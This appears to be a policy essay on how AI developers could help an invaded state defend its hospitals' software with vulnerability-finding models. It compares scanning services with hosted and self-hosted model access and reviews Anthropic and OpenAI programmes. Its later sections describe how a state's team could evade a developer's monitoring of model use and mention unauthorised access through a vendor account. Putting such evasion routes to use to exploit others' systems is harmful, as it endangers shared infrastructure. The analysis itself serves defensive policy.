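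Even with better criteria, a developer would still have to make political judgments about who gets access. If it gave access only to democracies, it would need to decide which countries count and what to do when an ally starts jailing journalists. If two rival governments each claimed to be legitimate, it would have to choose between them or help neither. Even a simpler rule, such as access for anyone who defends essential services, could be interpreted differently in different countries. An American company might think first of the suppliers that Americans depend on, while a Moldovan would think of Moldova's own cybersecurity agency.

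Responsibility is also hard to assign afterwards. If an exploit from the ministry's team shut down a hospital in a neutral country, the developer could say it only supplied the model, the team could say it only reported a flaw, and the army could say it was aiming at a railway. *Epistemic Delegation* describes a similar gap in responsibility with battlefield software, where a private system influences a decision that someone else formally makes.

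The case for letting developers choose is strongest just after they discover what a new model can do, because they then know more about its abilities and weaknesses than anyone else and can act within days. Public bodies were not ready to take over in the spring of 2026, when even the American and EU cyber agencies were still waiting for access to the model. If developers had waited for governments to agree on a list of recipients, software companies would have lost some of the time they needed to patch. In Ukraine, too, companies acted well before governments had organised.

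But governments can do this work well when they have prepared for it. The industry experts Schroeder consulted praised Britain's Foreign Office for channelling companies' help to Ukraine, partly because it faced fewer restrictions on moving money between civilian and military aid. The argument from speed also weakens with time, so while it is a good reason for a developer to choose the first recipients of a new model, it is a poor reason for the developer to still be choosing alone eight months later.

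Anthropic no longer chooses alone. In June the US government overrode its decisions by barring foreign nationals from two models, and since October the government and the company have jointly reviewed applicants for the highest access tier. This makes the choice more accountable to Americans, who can vote their government out. It adds much less accountability to Ukraine or the EU, whose defenders can now lose access if either the company or a government they did not elect decides against them.

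## Forms of AI help that work more like a protective service

In 2022 Microsoft scanned Ukrainian government systems itself and told officials what to fix. An AI developer could similarly help a state at war by running its model on the state's software and handing over the fixes. Because the state would never direct the model, this would remove much of the danger of early access, but the state would have to place a lot of trust in the developer.

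### Four ways to help one state

Suppose an enemy has just invaded the country with the vulnerable hospital database, and the health ministry asks a developer for help. The developer could offer:

- a scanning service, in which the ministry sends in its hospitals' software, and the developer's staff run the model and send back tested fixes
- limited access, in which the ministry's team uses the model on the developer's servers, but only on code that the ministry registered in advance
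- broad access, in which the team uses the hosted model on any software it likes, and the model rarely refuses
- a self-hosted copy, in which the developer hands over the weights and the team runs the model on the ministry's own servers

| | Scanning service | Limited access | Broad access | Self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use for attack | Small, but a fix can reveal the flaw | Considerable, because hospital software contains code that others use | Large | Large, and the team can remove the safeguards |
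| Developer's control | Decides what to scan and what to send | Can watch, narrow or end the use | Can watch or end the use, but can rarely tell attack from defence | None once the copy has arrived |
| What others could copy | Fixes, and the developer's list of flaws | Findings and logins | Findings, logins and many examples of exploit writing | All of that, and the weights |
| Effects on others | Good, if the developer tells the maintainers | Depend on whether the team reports what it finds | The same, for much more software | The same, with no records for the developer to check |
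| State's exposure if help ends | Keeps its fixes, but gets no more and has learnt little | Keeps fixes and findings, but loses the tool | As with limited access, but with more findings in hand | Keeps the tool, but gets no newer models |

Even the scanning service is riskier than a traffic filter. If the developer finds the flaw in the database program and sends the ministry a repaired version, the army could compare the two versions to find the flaw, then try to write an exploit with a downloadable model. It might succeed before the railways have the patch.

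The developer can prevent this by sending fixes for shared software to the maintainers, so that the ministry gets them when everyone else does. The hospitals then have to wait, perhaps for months. In the meantime, the developer could advise the ministry to block outside connections to the database, which protects the hospitals and reveals much less than a fix would. If only the ministry runs a booking system, the developer can send the ministry a fix directly, because that fix exposes nobody else.

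To enforce limited access, the developer could compare each file the model opens with the registered code. But organisations own little of the code in the modern programs they run. *Daybreak*, OpenAI's page for its defence programme, cites an estimate that open source underpins 70 to 90 percent of modern software. Limiting the model strictly to the ministry's own code would therefore leave much of the hospitals' software unchecked, while a looser limit would include the database program that the railways also run.

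One way around this is to let the model read everything but handle its findings according to whose code contains the flaw. The team would immediately see flaws in the ministry's own code. Flaws in shared code would go straight to the maintainers, and the team would learn only that the program has a problem and how to protect it. For shared software, limited access would then work almost like the scanning service.

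Broad access has a defensive advantage. The team could examine products it bought in compiled form, attack its own network as an intruder would, and follow a lead from one program to another without asking permission. In the first days of an invasion, the ministry may not have a full list of what needs checking. The upper tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI offer fall between limited and broad access because they allow exploit writing, but only against systems that the user owns or has permission to test.

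Only the self-hosted copy fits Ukraine's stated preference for models it can run itself. A state can already download and run open-weight models, so the developer's decision matters only for models stronger than those.

### What the scanning service costs the state

The first companies to help Ukraine saw relatively few of its secrets. Amazon's storage units carried encrypted records, and Microsoft scanned from outside, seeing what an intruder would see. An AI developer that scans source code has to read the code, and it ends up with a list of ways to break into the country's hospital computer systems.

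The ministry might trust the company and still worry about who else could see the list. Anthropic has reportedly sent engineers to help the NSA, which attacks foreign systems, use its Mythos model. That doesn't mean the NSA would see a client's findings, but the ministry couldn't check. ENISA's talks with Anthropic raised a similar question about how much access the company would have to EU systems.

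Hardware could reduce this worry. Some processors have a secure enclave, an isolated area designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read its contents. If the model scanned the code inside an enclave and sent the results only to the ministry, the developer's staff would never see the list. But then they could not check the findings or report flaws in shared software to its maintainers. Only the ministry would have the findings, which is the danger the scanning service was meant to avoid.

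The state would also have to wait for the developer's staff. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in important software over six months, and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two more years, even if the models found nothing else.

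Suppose the model finds 10 candidate flaws a day in the hospitals' software and the developer's staff check two a day, which is roughly Anthropic's ratio. After 30 days of war, they have checked 60 candidates and the ministry is waiting for answers on 240. The developer could move the ministry to the front of the queue, but another defender would wait longer. Staff in another country also wouldn't know which hospital can take its database offline tonight. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and no company has enough engineers to scan for all of them by hand.

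Finally, the state would depend on the developer's government. The June order, read literally, might have allowed a scanning service run by the developer's American staff, but the service would have stopped anyway when Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. A government could also forbid the delivery of fixes to pressure the state, much as Washington suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images in 2025. Still, losing the scanning service would hurt the hospitals less than losing a traffic filter or a cloud host.

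### Why patching holds everything up

By mid-2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had concluded that finding flaws was no longer the hardest part of defence. Scores on CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026.

Someone still has to check that each candidate flaw is real and tell the maintainers, who write and test a patch. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch. AI models increase the number of candidates and can help with the patches, but people do much of the remaining work, and there are few of them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90 percent of the code added in a year.

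Installing patches is often the slowest step. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that hospitals and utilities find it especially hard because patching disrupts their work.

The problem is worst for operational technology, meaning the controllers, control software and industrial networks that run power plants and waterworks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, operators often cannot take these systems offline, so known flaws can stay unfixed for years. A model that finds more flaws in a substation does little for an operator who has not been able to fix the known ones.

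Discussing Glasswing in October, Anthropic acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The company was launching a new programme that day, so it had some reason to stress how much remained to do. But its statement fits Mosk's finding that companies with Mythos disclosed far more flaws while attackers kept exploiting about as many as before.

The scanning service is more attractive to the invaded state than it first looks. If the ministry already has more flaws than it can fix, tested repairs and help installing them are worth more to it than a tool that finds more flaws.

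### What Anthropic and OpenAI already run

Anthropic's Cyber Mission, launched on 8 October, includes two forms of help that come close to a protective service. One is the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. Anthropic supplies models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect power grids and water utilities, and those companies find and fix flaws in their customers' systems (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*). The eleven founding partners include CrowdStrike, the industrial-security firms Dragos and Nozomi Networks, the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation, and consultancies such as Deloitte.

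A waterworks that gets help through a security company receives a protective service, because it gets repairs without using the model itself. The security company has hosted access to the model. An invaded state could use the same arrangement with a company it already knows, as Ukraine knew Mandiant before 2022. The developer would need fewer staff, and the security company's engineers could check findings on site.

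But one more company would then hold the list of flaws, and outsiders could get the list through that company. According to Just Security, an unauthorised group has already used Mythos Preview through the account of one of Anthropic's vendors.

Sabin notes that Anthropic has not said who will pay for the programme's computing, and that it is unclear how partners will test fixes without disrupting a utility. Anthropic is starting with a small group to learn what works. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, quotes Anthropic's warning that critical infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix".

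The Cyber Mission's other service, OSS Scanner, gives open-source projects regular free scans. Each report explains a flaw, demonstrates it and suggests a patch. Nobody at Anthropic checks the report before it goes out. Johnson says some projects had asked for everything the model found, reviewed or not, so they now get reports sooner but with some errors. Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000, according to Constantin.

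A report that shows how to exploit an unpatched flaw would help an attacker. The service is still fairly safe because the report goes to the people who maintain the software, who have strong reasons to fix the flaw. If Anthropic sent the same report to the ministry, the army could use it against the railways. A service that delivers exploits to the wrong client can therefore be as risky as access to the model.

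OpenAI made the opposite choice about checking. Its Patch the Planet programme, founded with the security company Trail of Bits, pays researchers to confirm findings and test patches before the maintainers see them. By OpenAI's count, the work covers 65 projects and has identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. That is about one accepted patch for every four issues, although some of those issues may not be real flaws. Human checking spares the maintainers false alarms, but it limits how many projects the researchers can take on.

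OpenAI also works through security companies. Since June, partners have been able to build its models into the products they sell, which OpenAI says "keeps direct model access in the hands of participating partners". By September, partners were announcing more than 35 such products and services. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. It says teams used this support to develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running. This is an encouraging sign that defenders can repair such systems during a crisis, but OpenAI does not say how many utilities took part or what they fixed.

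So far most of this help has gone to Americans. In June Anthropic set aside up to $15 million in credits for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, according to StateScoop. It has since helped more than half of the states. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment also starts in the United States. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. These credits pay for scans, but a hospital still has to pay people to install the patches.

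OpenAI said on 3 September that it intended to extend the programme to partner countries within weeks, and it made its offer to Ukraine on 23 September. The offer is reportedly for access to the model, so Ukraine's defenders would run the tool themselves.

### Proposals from before Glasswing

In May 2025, eleven months before Anthropic began Glasswing, researchers published a report on "differential access", which means deciding who can use AI's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do.

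One proposal sets out three approaches to access, depending on how risky an AI model's abilities are. For low-risk abilities, the developer should promote access, for example by publishing the model or subsidising its use. For riskier abilities, it should manage access by checking who users are and giving more access to the most trusted ones. For the riskiest, it should deny access by default and let in only a few defenders.

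The choice depends on the model and the defender. The researchers suggested grading a model's skills on a British government scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the level of a well-resourced state's hackers). A model that scores 2 in one skill and 5 in another counts as a 5. They judged defenders by how securely they could use the model and how much damage an attack on them would do. The ministry at war is a hard case because its hospitals are critical but a hostile intelligence service is trying to break into its accounts. For critical organisations with weak security, the researchers favoured help through a capable service provider.

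It also sketched four schemes, and developers have since tried versions of most of them:

| Proposal in May 2025 | What would happen | What developers have tried since |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Security companies get early access to build tools for power grids and similar systems | Anthropic's infrastructure programme and OpenAI's partner programme are close to it |
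| Authorisation for security researchers | The public model blocks exploit writing, and approved researchers can unlock it | OpenAI's Trusted Access and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program work this way |
| Rapid response force | A small group of major software and security companies uses the model to fix its own products | Project Glasswing |
| Adversarial testing as a service | The model's owner attacks clients' systems with their consent and tells them what to repair, but keeps the model | Only parts of it, such as OSS Scanner's code scans |

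The proposed response force closely resembles Glasswing. Writing in Lawfare in 2026, the researchers pointed out that their report had named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as possible members, and that all three became Glasswing partners. The researchers anticipated who would get access, but their report could not show that the scheme would make anyone safer.

Adversarial testing as a service is the proposal most like the protective services of 2022, and developers have tried it least. The report gives some reasons. The tester needs access to very sensitive systems. If a government is involved, clients may fear that it will keep the flaws secret to use in its own attacks. A company has little reason to pay to set up the service, and if it passes on the full cost, the clients who most need it may not be able to afford it. According to Johnson, Anthropic has supported some American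 states and infrastructure operators with break-in tests, so the idea may be spreading.

The report also contains the best objection to giving the invaded state only a scanning service. If developers keep strong models from most defenders, attackers who build or steal similar models will face defenders who have never used one. A ministry that had only received fixes would be equally inexperienced when the service ended.

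Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* calls Glasswing and Trusted Access important but limited in scope, and argues for a scheme set up by the US government. A federal scheme could include many more American defenders. A foreign ministry might benefit too, but it would depend even more on decisions in Washington.

### Conditions to settle before a crisis

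In August OpenAI and Anthropic joined an open letter which, among other things, urged AI companies to give defenders their most capable models for incident response during major cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarises it. An invasion would surely count as such an emergency, but it is a bad time to negotiate terms. A developer and a ministry could agree on five conditions beforehand:

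| Condition | Example of a term | Could anyone detect a breach of hosted access? | With a self-hosted copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Only software and networks that the ministry has registered | Often, while the team is using the model, but not when someone uses an exploit later | No |
| Duty to report findings | Flaws in shared software go to the maintainers within three days | Mostly, if the developer checks its records | No |
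| Logging | The developer keeps records of all sessions for six months | By the team, yes. By the developer, hardly ever | The ministry could switch the logs off |
| Notice before withdrawal | 30 days, except after serious misuse | Yes, at once | Hardly matters, because the copy keeps running |
| End date | Access lapses after 90 days unless both sides renew it | Yes, because the accounts close | The ministry could promise to delete the copy, but nobody could check |

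The developer would catch careless breaches of the rule on targets. If the team told the model to probe a railway's server over the internet, the developer's records would show the server's address. But the team could install the railway's software on a machine in its own laboratory. The hospitals use the same database program as the railway, so the developer would see nothing odd.

The duty to report is the most valuable of the five for everyone outside the country. The developer could compare the flaws in its records with those the maintainers received. The team could evade this check by stopping the model just before it confirmed a flaw and finishing the job by hand or with a different model, but it would lose much of the benefit of the better model. The developer could also test the team in peacetime by letting it scan a program with a flaw that the developer had already reported privately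 to the maintainers, then checking whether the team reported it too.

Having the developer send the reports itself would be simpler and would avoid relying on the team. Either way, the team would have a usable exploit until others installed the patch, so the duty to report shortens the time in which the army could use an exploit but does not prevent its use.

Logs need both a minimum and a maximum retention period. If the developer deletes them after 30 days, the ministry can't use them to check whether the team reported a flaw it found two months ago. Keeping them for longer puts the ministry at risk, because they describe how to break into its hospitals, and details shared with trusted partners can leak, as Microsoft has found. The ministry also could not tell if the developer kept the logs longer than agreed or showed them to its own government. An independent auditor could check some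 of this if both sides chose one before the war.

A developer cannot hide that it has broken a promise of notice, but the ministry may have no remedy if a government order caused the breach, as in June. The promise would still protect the ministry from a developer that lost interest or wanted more money. However, a dishonest team could spend the 30 days collecting as many flaws as possible. The developer could prevent this by blocking new searches during the notice period while still helping the team patch the flaws it had already found.

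An end date makes it easier for a developer to withdraw help that a ministry's hospitals rely on. Both sides have to review every 90 days whether the team has kept to the terms and whether the state still needs this model. They might agree to drop most of the restrictions once anyone can download an equally capable model.
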